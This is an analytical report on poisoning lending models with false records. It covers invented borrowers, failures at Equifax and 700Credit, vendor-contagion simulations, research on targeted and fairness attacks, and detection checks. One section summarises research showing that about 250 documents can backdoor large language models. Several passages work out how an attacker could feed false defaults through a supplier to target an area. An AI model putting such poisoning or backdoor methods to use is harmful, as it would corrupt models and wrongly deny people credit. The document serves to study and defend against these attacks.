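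Defaults by invented borrowers blur the difference between good and bad credit histories. Suppose 200 of 10,000 genuine borrowers with long, spotless records default, a rate of 2%. Adding 100 invented borrowers with equally spotless records, who all default, raises the recorded rate to about 3% (300 out of 10,100), so the model overestimates the risk of genuine borrowers in the group by about half. If borrowers with missed payments default at a rate of 20%, their odds of default are about 12 times those of borrowers with spotless records before the fraud, but only about 8 times after it. The model therefore gives less weight to a good record and ranks genuine applicants less accurately.

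Lenders can also record the wrong reason for the loss. When a thief borrows in a real person's name, the victim usually complains, and the lender can reclassify the debt as fraud. An invented borrower usually leaves no victim to complain, so the lender sees only a customer who stopped paying. In *Fraud contamination in credit risk models*, written for the UK consultancy Jaywing, Archer (2026) points out that modellers assume accounts go bad for reasons such as income shocks or too much debt. A model trained on frauds labelled as bad accounts is therefore fitted to them as if they were cases of financial hardship.

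A lending model trained on false accounts finds patterns in whatever the invented borrowers have in common. In the New Jersey case, that could have included shared mailing addresses, authorised-user accounts, and owning or working for a small company. Some real people share these traits, such as a young adult who began as an authorised user on a parent's card, or the owner of a new business. If a ring concentrated its identities in one area and listed them as business owners, a lender's model could learn almost the same spurious association as in the worked example, even though nobody intended it.

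No published measurement shows that this happened in 2013, and the fraud was probably too small to have a large effect on national credit scores. The ring's 25,000 cards were about 0.002% of the accounts that each bureau updated in a month, and the ring operated across dozens of states. A single company that had issued many of the cards could have seen a larger effect on its own model.

Archer thinks the problem is widespread and claims that a sizeable share of what UK lenders write off as credit losses is fraud. But the figures he cites are for payment fraud and for types of fraud that industry bodies record, and none includes mislabelled loans. His warning that tests against past outcomes will miss the problem is better supported. They would miss it for the same reason that the held-back records do in the worked example.

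Archer suggests that lenders look instead for borrowers who miss their first payment, borrowers whom debt collectors never manage to contact, and unexpected defaults among people with flawless files. A test based on first payments would have missed the New Jersey ring, which paid for a while. He also recommends searching old accounts for networks of linked identities and removing the fraudulent ones, whatever their label, before retraining. The ring had about four invented people per address, and such a search could find links of that kind.

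Credit washing distorts a model in two ways. First, past defaulters with washed files raise the default rate of the group with clean records, much as the invented borrowers do. Second, if the lender also takes its labels from old bureau files, each deleted default makes a segment look safer than it is. In the worked example, deleting about 105 of the area's defaults would lower its recorded default rate as much as adding 2,000 false repaid loans.

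Poisoning a model with false defaults would take less work than the New Jersey ring's fraud. The attacker would need only a furnisher whose records a lender trains on, with no cards, terminals or people to collect the money. He would also be harder to catch. The card companies had every reason to help the FBI because they had lost $200 million, but no lender loses money when a sham company reports a default on a loan that nobody made.

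## Two failures at credit-data suppliers: Equifax in 2022 and 700Credit in 2025

The New Jersey ring fed false records to the credit bureaus from outside. In two later cases, the failure was at a supplier or one of its business partners. Because of a programming error, Equifax sent lenders wrong credit scores for about three weeks in 2022. In 2025, intruders copied the personal data of about 5.8 million people from 700Credit, which supplies credit reports to car dealers. Neither case is known to have involved poisoning, but both help explain why someone who wanted to poison a lending model might go through a supplier instead of attacking the lender.

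### How Equifax came to send wrong scores

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on the server that calculates credit scores from consumers' files. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The company had put "test code" into its live system.

Many features used in a credit score depend on dates. Suppose a model counts late payments from the past 24 months, but its date is stuck one year behind. A payment missed 30 months ago appears to be 18 months old and counts against the borrower. A payment missed six months ago falls after the model's date and may not count. The same fault can therefore lower one person's score and raise another's. Equifax also sold some of the wrong features separately, so scores that other companies calculated from them may have been wrong too.

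The published figures measure different things. Equifax estimated that the fault might have affected about 12% of its credit reports from the period, according to Freddie Mac (2022), a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders. A later settlement covers about 4 million people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). Most of these people probably saw only a small change in their scores. The CFPB, drawing on Equifax's analysis, found that over 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, and that 139,000 of them had lost 25 points or more, on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850.

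Equifax (2022) said in its public statement that fewer than 300,000 people had their scores shift by 25 points or more, but it did not separate rises from falls. If both counts cover the same people, up to 160,000 had scores at least 25 points too high, and lenders may have approved some loans they would otherwise have refused.

Equifax discovered the error in March, partly fixed it on 6 April and finished on 8 April, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. Equifax therefore kept sending out wrong scores for at least six days after the discovery. None of the official accounts mentions a lender that noticed the problem before Equifax did, although about one report in eight may have been affected.

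The first public reports appeared on 27 May, seven weeks after the partial fix, according to a law firm's note on the case, Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (2023). Lenders may have learned of the problem about a week before the trade press, according to an anonymous source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General says Equifax notified the affected lenders in the summer, which may refer to a later, more specific notice. Most consumers had little chance of finding out before 2 August, when the Wall Street Journal reported the story and Equifax published its statement (Fortune, 2022).

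Equifax offered to reimburse lenders that corrected customers' interest rates, and dozens of lenders and insurers accepted. In January 2025, the CFPB fined the company $15 million, which also covered its handling of consumers' disputes. Pennsylvania had already collected $470,000, and New York settled for $725,000, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. On 17 August 2026, a judge provisionally approved a $100 million settlement of the class action. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), from Gibbs Mura, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives 22 January 2027 as the date of the final hearing. Equifax has not admitted breaking the law.

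### What the fault did to the data

The wrong scores could later enter lenders' training data, but the effect on a model would be slight. If applications arrive evenly through the year, the 23 days account for about 6% of them, and the 12% of those with wrong scores make up about 0.8% of the year's records. The labels on these records are still correct. The CFPB's findings don't tie the errors to one area or type of job, so they would mostly act as noise.

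Equifax could also work out what the scores should have been. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes how the company compared the scores it had sent with simulated scores from the corrected code. This worked because the underlying files were intact. After a poisoning attack, the files are wrong, and rerunning the correct code on them would reproduce the error.

A separate Equifax mistake in the same month did change files, and the CFPB found that it duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 of them. Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the cleanup, it found 10,000 more cases from a period that began in January 2020 or earlier. A lender that drew a training sample from the bureau's files in the summer of 2022 could have received some debts twice. The number of affected files is small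 for a national bureau, but the case shows that a known error can stay in the data for months after the code that caused it is fixed.

### The intrusion at 700Credit

700Credit provides credit reports and identity checks to car dealers, who use them when a customer applies for finance. It serves roughly 18,000 dealerships, according to SecurityWeek. The company shares data with partners through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one company's software request data from another's.

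In July 2025, hackers broke into the system of one such partner. American Banker reports that they wanted to learn how the API worked and then exploited a vulnerability in it. The partner did not warn 700Credit, according to Top Class Actions (2025), a consumer-lawsuit website and so a weak source.

700Credit discovered the attack on 25 October. ClassActionU's *700Credit Data Breach* places the theft between 25 and 27 October, while Top Class Actions describes a sustained attack that began on 25 October and lasted two weeks. July is therefore when the hackers got into the partner's system, but they may not have started copying records until months later.

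The stolen data included names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers that dealers had collected between May and October 2025, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Nessel Urges Consumers to Protect Their Personal Information Following 700Credit Data Breach* (2025). 700Credit reported the figure of about 5.8 million people in a filing with Maine's attorney general. In the consumer notice it filed there, the company stated that certain records "were copied without authorization". It later agreed to pay $17.5 million to settle a class action, according to *$17.5M 700Credit Settlement Resolves Class Action Lawsuit Over October 2025 Data Breach*.

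Copying records and changing them normally require different permissions. A well-designed API for looking up customers' details would reject attempts to change them. To alter records, the intruders would have needed an interface that accepts updates or access to the underlying database, and the theft is not evidence that they had either.

Even with write access, the attackers would have had difficulty poisoning a model. 700Credit passes on credit reports from the bureaus, which keep the original files. A false entry in 700Credit's copy could have led a lender to deny one customer a car loan, but it would not have changed the bureau's file. The labels would still have come from the lender's own records.

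An attacker could also use the stolen details to attach false loans to real people in a chosen postal area, because bureaus use the same details to match incoming records to people. The attacker would still need a furnisher to report the loans. 700Credit had seen no sign of identity theft when it notified customers.

### Why an attacker might choose a supplier

A lender usually has no way of checking a bureau's data against the truth. Suppose a lender received 10,000 scores from Equifax during the fault, and 12% of them were 15 points too low. Its average score would have fallen by 1.8 points. The real shift was probably smaller, because some of the errors were upward. If scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, chance alone moves an average of 10,000 scores by about one point, and ordinary changes in who applies can easily move it further. A single applicant's score would not have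 looked suspicious either, since a score lowered by 25 points would still be well within the normal range.

Lenders were nevertheless responsible for correcting the data, and Fannie Mae, the other large government-sponsored buyer of mortgages, reminded them of this after the fault, HousingWire reported. In practice, they had to wait for Equifax and its resellers to send new scores. Both mortgage buyers also promised not to make a lender buy back a loan solely because of a wrong score, according to the law firm Orrick (2022). This was fair to lenders that could not have known the scores were wrong, but it also gave them less reason to look for such errors.

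Lenders generally accept a bureau's data as delivered, and the CFPB found that Equifax treated its furnishers' data in much the same way. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month and, in the vast majority, accepted the furnisher's answer without any review, even when it held information that contradicted the answer. It also had no process for considering whether a dispute reflected a wider problem with the furnisher. If fifty residents of the area in the worked example had disputed false defaults from the same sham lender, Equifax could have handled each dispute as an isolated case.

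Corrections did not always last. Some furnishers sent batch files that overwrote information Equifax might already have corrected. The company's block on deleted entries also failed if a different furnisher reported the same debt, as happens when a lender sells the debt to a collector. An attacker with two sham companies could use one to delete a disputed default and the other to report it again as a debt it had bought. The CFPB's order requires Equifax to close these gaps and to identify furnishers whose persistent failures justify removing their data. The findings concern Equifax only, and the company did not admit them.

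Suppliers also have suppliers. In the 700Credit case, a car lender might have dealt with a dealer, which dealt with 700Credit, which dealt with the partner that the hackers first broke into. The lender had no obvious reason to know the partner existed.

Equifax relied on an outside vendor for bankruptcy records. The CFPB found that Equifax did not meaningfully audit, monitor or test this vendor's data, and that its policies did not provide for staff to check the federal courts' inexpensive online records. A false bankruptcy record matters more for training than a wrong address, because an adverse public record can be enough to label a borrower as bad. The false record could pass from the vendor through Equifax to a lender and become a false label in the lender's training data.

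Finally, competing lenders buy from the same few sources. The wrong Equifax scores went to JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally, among others, according to Money's *Credit Score Snafu*, which repeats the Wall Street Journal's reporting. An applicant wrongly refused by one lender can normally try another. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all three refuse only 0.8% of good applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they make the same mistakes because they rely on the same false records, all three refuse 20%.

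Even a partial overlap makes a large difference. Suppose false records from a shared source cause all three lenders to refuse the same 5% of good applicants, and independent mistakes raise each lender's total to 20%. About 5.4% of good applicants are then refused by all three, nearly seven times as many as without the overlap. None of the lenders has a repayment record for these people, so a lender that looks up how its refused applicants repaid elsewhere, one of the remedies in the worked example, would find nothing about them.

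One advantage of sharing is that more lenders have a chance to notice an error, but this doesn't seem to have helped much in the Equifax case.

### A simulation of one compromised vendor

In *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, Leytes (2026) simulates what happens when an attacker compromises a firm that supplies AI services to many banks. Leytes works for NICE Actimize, a company that sells software to fight financial crime. The simulation has 60 vendors and 220 banks. The average bank uses about 11 vendors, and the largest vendor serves 194 banks.

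The attack spreads in three stages. On each simulated day, a compromised vendor has a 10% chance of infecting any other vendor that serves one of the same banks, and an 18% chance of recovering, after which it is immune. A compromised vendor can also impair each bank it serves, with a probability that rises with the bank's dependence on AI and the share of its AI work that passes through the vendor. Once a bank's impairment reaches 40%, it passes losses on to banks exposed to it through loans or other ties. A bank defaults when these losses use up about 94% of its required capital cushion.

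| Importance of the first vendor hit | Banks impaired at the peak | Banks that default | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 128 | 8.1 | $1,612 billion |
| Medium | 71 | 1.4 | $194 billion |
| Low | 12 | 0 | Almost none |

The figures are averages from 150 runs. In another test, when an attack began at ten minor vendors at once, it impaired about 27 banks and caused almost no loss. Within the simulation, the danger comes from a few vendors that serve most of the banks, which supports the general point about shared sources.

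The sizes of the losses mean little, and Leytes warns against reading them as forecasts for real institutions. All the data are artificial, and much of the damage comes from assuming that vendors infect each other merely because they share a customer. With the chosen settings, the first compromised vendor would infect about 23 others before it recovered, if none of them were already infected. At the peak of the most serious attacks, 43 of the 60 vendors are compromised. Leytes concedes that real attacks spread through shared code and login systems, which vendors with a common customer don't necessarily have. Nothing suggests that the fault behind Equifax's wrong scores spread to Experian or TransUnion.

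The simulation is also too coarse to represent poisoned training data. It treats an outage, a tampered model and a theft of data as the same kind of shock, so it would not distinguish the Equifax fault from the 700Credit theft. In the simulation, a vendor stops doing harm as soon as it recovers, which takes five or six days on average. False defaults in a lender's training data would keep affecting its model long after the supplier had fixed the problem.

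Leytes also measures the damage mainly by what banks lose. In the worked example, a poisoned model wrongly refuses residents credit, but the lender loses only a little profit. A supervisor watching for bank losses would probably miss such an attack, however many lenders it affected.

### Routes that may be easier

An insider at the lender could do the same damage with less effort. An employee who can edit the training table does not need to set up a furnisher, invent borrowers or wait for a bureau to pass on the records. In the worked example, they could double the area's default rate by relabelling 200 repaid loans as defaults. They could do it just before retraining and check afterwards whether it had worked. An intruder who got into the lender's systems would have the same advantages.

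The Equifax fault supports this view. The change behind it came through the company's ordinary process for updating code, without a break-in or a fake loan. If an honest mistake by staff could affect about 12% of reports, a dishonest employee with the same access might affect as many on purpose, and could target one group.

An attacker who goes through a supplier may also need far more false records than in the worked example. There, every false loan reaches the lender, as it would if the lender bought the supplier's complete loan histories. If the lender instead trained on a random one-in-ten sample of a bureau's files, the attacker would have to report about 2,500 false defaults in the area to get 250 into the training data, and that many would be harder to hide among a furnisher's other loans.

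Insiders at a lender run a greater risk of being caught than attackers who go through a supplier, because few people can edit a training table and the lender may log changes. An insider can also usually reach only one lender. There is no confirmed case of someone poisoning a lending model through a supplier, so we can't tell from past attacks which route attackers prefer. An employee with a grudge against their bank would probably find it easier to tamper with the bank's own database. A supplier makes more sense as a target for someone who has no access to any lender, or who wants several lenders to refuse the same people.

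## Experiments that poisoned loan and income models

Researchers have no confirmed attack on a lending model to study, so they poison their own models. The experiments closest to lending use public data on loans, incomes and credit ratings. False records seriously damaged the models in several of these experiments, but the results depend heavily on how many records the attacker adds and what he knows about the model.

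### Choosing the records that do the most damage

The attacker in the worked example chooses his false records by common sense. He labels them as defaults and places them in the area he wants to harm. In research, software often makes the choice. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied this for linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a yes-or-no outcome. They describe the attacker's task as one problem inside another:

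choose P to make E(θ) as large as possible, where θ minimises L(T + P)

T is the set of genuine training records, P is the set of false ones, and θ is the model's weights. L is the error that the lender minimises in training, and E is the model's error on a separate set of genuine records. The inner problem is the lender's ordinary training. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the false records that make E as large as possible after the lender has trained on them. The outer problem is hard to solve because any change to a false record also changes the fitted weights. The software therefore adjusts the false records in small steps and stops when E no longer rises, though a more damaging set may exist. The attacker can add only a limited number of records, and their values have to stay within the range of the genuine data.

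One of the three datasets held 887,383 LendingClub loans, but the researchers used only 1,400 to match the size of their smallest dataset. The model predicted a loan's interest rate, not whether the borrower would default. One of its features was the amount of principal already repaid, which no lender knows when someone applies. So although the data come from lending, a lender could not use the model to approve applicants.

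The researchers tested training sets in which 4% to 20% of the records were false. They used a third of the data for training, so 20% means about 117 false records added to 467 genuine ones. At 20%, the best attack on LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights, produced a mean squared error of 0.038, compared with 0.027 for an older attack, with interest rates scaled from 0 to 1. If the highest and lowest rates were 20 percentage points apart, the typical errors would be 3.9 and 3.3 points.

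On house prices, the new attack produced an error almost seven times as large as the older one did. Jagielski and colleagues note that a linear model did not fit the loan data well even before the poisoning, and suggest that false records do more harm when the model fits the genuine data well. In a test on medical data, 20% false records changed the recommended dose of the blood thinner warfarin by at least 139% for half of the patients.

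In the loan experiments, keeping the training data secret would have done almost nothing to protect a lender from an attacker working through a supplier. When the researchers designed the false records using a substitute sample, the model's error was between 1% lower and 11% higher than when they used the real training data. A simple statistical attack would also have suited such an attacker, because it needed little information about the model and took about a hundredth of a second. On LASSO, it beat the best optimised attack by 11%.

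But these attacks aim to make the model wrong about everyone, which a lender is likely to notice. Jagielski and colleagues explain that attackers could use the same mathematics to change predictions only for chosen cases, but they leave testing this to later work.

### Attacks on one group

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who wants to harm one group and can only add records. He cannot see the training data or the model's weights, but he has a similar dataset and knows what type of model the victim uses. Apart from knowing the model type, he is much like someone who feeds false loans to a credit bureau. *Fragile Giants* (2024) describes such an attack as targeting a distribution instead of isolated points, so in lending it would affect people who have not yet applied.

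The researchers defined groups in two ways. In feature matching, a group is everyone who shares certain recorded values, such as education level, race and gender. In clustering, software sorts the attacker's own data into groups of similar records, and the attacker picks one that looks vulnerable. With either method, the attacker then copies records of group members from this data, gives all the copies the same wrong label and adds them to the training set.

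The researchers tested this on the Adult data, a standard collection of 48,843 records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The features include occupation and class of work, such as self-employed or government. Before the attack, a small neural network classified 83.7% of people correctly. Each feature-matched group had 10 to 100 members. The researchers did not match on occupation or class of work, so none of these groups corresponds directly to an employment type.

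The table shows how much the error rate rose within the attacked groups, in percentage points.

| Groups formed by | False records per genuine member | Worst group | Average of worst five | Average of worst ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | 0.5 | 31.1 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Feature matching | 1 | 46.7 | 21.0 | 14.8 |
| Feature matching | 2 | 25.0 | 19.5 | 16.0 |
| Clustering | 0.5 | 33.3 | 19.1 | 12.1 |
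| Clustering | 1 | 37.5 | 34.3 | 24.0 |
| Clustering | 2 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 22.4 |

Clusters were easier to poison than groups matched by features. In one feature-matched group, Black women whose education ended with high school, the model's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 76.7% when the attacker added two false records for each genuine one. More false records did not always do more damage, which Jagielski and colleagues attribute to the unpredictable way neural networks train.

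The figures for the worst group are unreliable, and the averages over five or ten groups are safer to use. Each worst-group figure comes from the most damaged of many small groups, so some of the damage may be due to chance. Several are also close to simple fractions (one third, three eighths, two thirds), which suggests they were calculated from very few test records. The paper's text attributes the most striking figure, 66.7%, to 48 false records, but its table gives 48 as the size of the group, in which case the attacker added about 96.

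When the attacker added one false record per group member, the model's error rate outside the five worst-hit groups rose by 1.4 points on average. Even a small rise there can affect more people than a large rise within an attacked group. If 45 of 16,000 people belong to the group, a 34.3-point rise in their error rate means about 15 more of them are misclassified, while a 1.4-point rise among everyone else means about 220 more. Some of the rise outside the attacked groups is probably ordinary variation between training runs, since in one test on film reviews the error there fell slightly. In the worked example, the regression likewise harmed self-employed people outside the poisoned area.

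False records did more damage to more flexible models. In a test on photographs of faces, the researchers trained only the last layer of one model and every layer of a second, more flexible one. With one false record per member, the error rate in the five worst-hit clusters rose by 13 points in the first model and by 39 points in the second. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn separate rules for separate groups, as the decision tree in the worked example does.

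### Why some groups are easier to poison

The damage varied widely from group to group, and Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) tried to explain why in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*. They used a linear support vector machine, a model that separates two classes with a straight boundary. For each group, they looked for the smallest number of false records that made the model misclassify at least half the group, then divided it by the number of genuine training records. Because they could not be sure of finding the true minimum, they ran several strong attacks and used the successful one that needed the fewest false records.

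The experiments began with artificial two-dimensional data. When the two classes overlapped a lot, nearly all groups were vulnerable, and to a similar degree. Vulnerability depended much more on the individual group when the classes were far apart, for example on where the group lay relative to the rest of the data.

The most useful predictor of how easily a group could be poisoned was the difference in loss (the quantity that training minimises) between two models, both measured on the genuine data. One is the normal model, and the other misclassifies the group but otherwise fits as well as possible. If the second model's loss is only slightly higher, the group is easy to poison, because a few false records are enough to make that model fit better than the normal one. This also held for the Adult data. Rose and colleagues found that descriptions a person would recognise could explain the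 differences within a selected set of groups, but were hard to generalise to others.

The area in the worked example is easy to poison for the same reason. It has its own column, so the model can overestimate the residents' risk and still fit the rest of the data almost as well.

Blattner and Nelson found that borrowers who repay and borrowers who default also look much alike in their credit files, especially when those files are thin. If the results on artificial data apply to lending, most segments would be vulnerable, so a lender could not assume that an attacker had to find an unusually weak one.

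### Attacks that make a model less fair

An attacker can also target the gap in how a model treats two groups. Researchers measure this gap in several ways. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and 80 in each group would repay. The lender approves 70 men, 64 of whom would repay, and 60 women, 52 of whom would repay.

- The *statistical parity difference* compares approval rates. Here it is 70% minus 60%, or 10 percentage points.
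- The *equality of opportunity difference* compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Here it is 80% (64 of 80) minus 65% (52 of 80), or 15 points.
- The *disparate impact ratio* divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's. Here it is 60/70, or 0.86. Under the four-fifths rule, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposed for judging such gaps, the ratio should be at least 0.8.

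Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack to lower the disparate impact ratio. Their software picks false records that push members of the disadvantaged group towards refusal and members of the other group towards approval. They tested it on 2,000 artificial records and on a model that predicts reoffending, using data about more than 6,000 criminal defendants. The attack increased the disparity without a large loss of accuracy. It worked both when they had full access to the model and training data and when they had only similar data and designed the false records against a substitute model.

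In *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020) used the German Credit data, which describe 1,000 people with 20 features each and label them as good or bad credit risks. They divided the people into two groups by gender and used 80% of the records for training.

The researchers tested two kinds of attack. In the anchoring attack, the attacker picks a woman with good credit and adds records with nearly the same features, the same gender and a "bad" label. For men with bad credit, the attacker adds similar male records labeled "good". In the influence attack, software adjusts the false records to strengthen the link between gender and the model's decision. One setting controls the balance between strengthening this link and making the model less accurate.

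Both attacks widened the gaps, and the influence attack widened them most. The anchoring attack harmed fairness more than the method of Solans and colleagues in most comparisons. An earlier attack, designed only to reduce accuracy, did so greatly but had a weaker effect on fairness. Mehrabi and colleagues present these results in charts and do not state how many points the gaps grew on the credit data.

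The experiment gave the attacker a lot of help. It allowed up to one false record for every genuine one, and even one for every ten would add 80 false records to 800 genuine ones. The software took the genuine training data as input, and the influence attack also used the test data on which the researchers measured its success. An outsider who reports loans to a bureau would have neither. The anchoring attack depends less on this data because it mostly needs realistic people to copy, and it is also much faster.

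Mehrabi and colleagues suggest that someone might poison a government agency's model to make it look unfair and discredit it. A lender's competitor or political opponent could have the same motive. *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning* (2021) describes a framework for attacking accuracy and fairness together, but its three attacks are indiscriminate, and it leaves attacks on chosen cases to future work.

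An attack on a single postal area could barely show up in these measures. Suppose the fictional lender used to approve 70% of both minority applicants and others, wherever they lived, but now refuses everyone in the poisoned area. As in the earlier example, 8% of minority applicants and 0.5% of the others live there. The approval rates fall to 64.4% for minority applicants and 69.7% for the others, giving a disparate impact ratio of 0.92, which still meets the four-fifths rule.

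### How many labels it takes to change one decision

Some attackers may care about only one application, perhaps their own. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how many training labels an attacker would have to change to flip one decision. The attacker in their study cannot add records or alter features, and knows that the model is linear but not how the lender fits it.

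They define robustness as the smallest number of training labels that must be changed for some linear model to match every label in the altered data and give the chosen applicant the desired decision. They prove that finding this number is NP-complete, which means that no known method can do it quickly for all large datasets. Their tool therefore calculates a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, it splits the data into blocks, solves the problem exactly for each block and adds up the answers. For the upper limit, it trains a model that favours the desired decision and counts how many original labels that model contradicts.

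One of their datasets has 11,200 training loans with 18 features, and 2,800 test cases. The average upper limit was 3,548 labels, or 32% of the training set, and the average lower limit was 111, or 1%. When the researchers changed the labels counted in the upper limit and trained a new model, it gave the desired decision 93% of the time. On census income data with 80,136 training records, the average upper limit was 2,542 labels, or 3%, but changing them produced the desired decision only 33% of the time. In an example with handwritten digits, changing only two labels made the model classify a 0 as a 4.

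The loan figures overstate how many labels an attacker must change, because the definition requires a linear model that agrees with every label. No linear model can perfectly separate borrowers who repay from those who default. If the best one got 1,000 of the 11,200 loans wrong before any attack, the measure would count about 1,000 labels as changed, although the attacker doesn't need to change them. He only has to move the boundary far enough to change the decision on one applicant.

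A comparison in the same paper supports this. Yang, Xu and Yu's 2023 tool works only if the attacker knows the victim's model and how it is fitted. In the loan cases it solved, it needed to change an average of only 42 labels, which is below the average lower limit of 111. However, the two averages cover different cases, and the ones the older tool solved were probably easier. The share it solved is also unclear, because the results table gives 60%, but another average in the same row, which counts every failure as 11,200 labels, implies about 10%. The older tool's changes also produced the desired decision only 46% of the time. The average of 42 is therefore best read as a sign that some decisions depend on less than half a percent of the labels.

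Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the method could help refused applicants. An applicant could ask which labels her refusal depended on and challenge any that were wrong. She would need access to the lender's training data, or the lender would have to run the search for her.

### How far the results apply to lenders

In one way, these experiments probably overstate how many false records an attack on a lender would take. Their classifiers generally pick the more likely of two outcomes, so an attacker has to push the probability of the desired outcome for a group past 50%. A lender refuses applicants at a much lower risk of default. In the worked example, raising the area's recorded default rate to 50% would take 1,600 false defaults, but raising it above the 12% cut-off takes only 46. That is one false record for every 43 genuine ones, whereas the attackers of the Adult data added 0.5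 to 2 records for each genuine member of the targeted group.

The small datasets, however, make attacks look easier than they would be against a large lender. To make up 20% of the combined file, an attacker needs about a hundred false records if the lender has a few hundred loans, but 25,000 if it has 100,000, far more than a sham company could easily report. Results for attacks on all borrowers depend on the false records' share of the whole file, so they have limited relevance to large lenders. Results for attacks on one group are more relevant because the attacker has to outweigh only that group's records.

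Most of the studies also let the attacker choose the false records more precisely than a supplier's data might allow. The attacker may control a borrower's name, address and payment history at a bureau, but a lender will usually combine these with its own application data. The experiments also leave out the steps between receiving the records and training the model, such as matching a record to a person, drawing a sample or discarding loans that fail a check, and each step could remove some of the false records or change their features. Zeng and colleagues note that results are hard to reproduce because financial data are private. This privacy also makes it hard to find out how many false records would get through.

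The loan, credit and income experiments here used linear models or small neural networks, not the boosted trees that many lenders now use. It is possible to work out roughly how such trees would respond. In a widely used design, the correction that a tree makes to the log-odds of a group of records is

Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ) / (Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + λ)

where y is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, p is the current estimate, and λ is a penalty that holds back corrections based on little evidence. A common setting is λ = 1. Take the 550 self-employed borrowers recorded in the poisoned area, and suppose the current estimate for each is 5.3%. The sum of p(1 − p) is then about 28, so the penalty shrinks the correction by less than 4%. For a group of 20 records, the sum is about 1, and the penalty halves the correction. It would therefore protect very small groups but not the segment in the worked example. This is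 a calculation and not an experiment, and it assumes that the tree separates that group from the rest in the first place. Whether it does so depends on settings such as the number of questions each tree may ask.

These experiments also provide little evidence about slow attacks. In each one, the researchers added all the false records to the training set before training the model. An attacker working through a supplier would add them gradually, and once the lender began refusing residents, there would be fewer new genuine loans to dilute the false records. But the lender would also have several chances to notice the change. The test of gradual poisoning described by Zeng and colleagues does not fill this gap, because it did not include a lender choosing its borrowers.

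The experiments show that an attacker with similar data can harm one group in tabular data without seeing the model. They do not reliably show how many false records an attack on a real lender would need.

### Why 250 documents do not settle the number

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in large language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The researchers trained the models on between 6 billion and 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents compromised them to a similar degree. The number of documents needed also stayed nearly constant when the researchers poisoned models during fine-tuning, a later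 stage of training on more specialised data.

The worked example also has 250 false records, but this is a coincidence. The language-model attack creates a backdoor, and an attacker can choose a trigger that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. Adding clean text then does little to weaken the backdoor, because little of that text contains the trigger and can train the model to respond to it differently.

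A postal area is different because it has real residents, most of whom repay their loans. Their records dilute the false defaults, so the attacker needs more false defaults in areas with more genuine loans. If the true default rate is 10% and the cut-off is 12%, the attacker needs 46 false defaults for an area with 2,000 genuine records, 455 for one with 20,000 and 4,546 for one with 200,000.

The size of the rest of the file hardly matters, however. An attacker needs 46 false defaults in the area with 2,000 records whether the lender has 98,000 loans elsewhere or 9.8 million. Jagielski and colleagues prove a similar result for models that decide each group's outcome from that group's own records. However large the dataset is, an attacker can very probably succeed with fewer false records than twice the smallest group's expected size.

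A credit model could also have a true backdoor, triggered by a combination of employer and loan amount that never occurs in genuine records. Because no genuine loans would contradict the pattern, the number of false records needed would depend mainly on how many it takes for the model to treat the combination as a separate group. In *Hidden Tails*, 25 records were enough for a postal prefix to get its own column. For a boosted tree, the penalty calculated above suggests that a few dozen might be enough, though that would need testing.

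Such a backdoor would help the attacker get loans he does not intend to repay. It would not make the model refuse applicants from a particular postal area or in an ordinary type of employment, because their applications would not contain the trigger.

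## Checks on the records and on the model: what they would find and miss

A lender that bought the false loans in the worked example could notice them as they arrive, while it prepares the training data, or after it has fitted the model. If it compared the area's default rate with a figure from before the attack, it would probably notice them within months. The measure lenders most commonly use to monitor their data would miss the attack, and so would several of researchers' defences against poisoning.

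### Changes in who is in the data

Lenders regularly check whether the people they now score still resemble those whose records they used to build the model. They can do this at once, whereas a comparison of predicted with actual defaults has to wait until the loans have had time to fail. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, define it as

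PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) log(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the share of records in group j when the lender built the model, and Pⱼ is the share now. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and more than 0.25 a substantial one.

In the worked example, the area's share of the records rises from 2.00% to 2.24% (2,250 of 100,250). With everyone else as the second group, the calculation is

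(0.0224 − 0.0200) log(0.0224 / 0.0200) + (0.9776 − 0.9800) log(0.9776 / 0.9800) ≈ 0.0003

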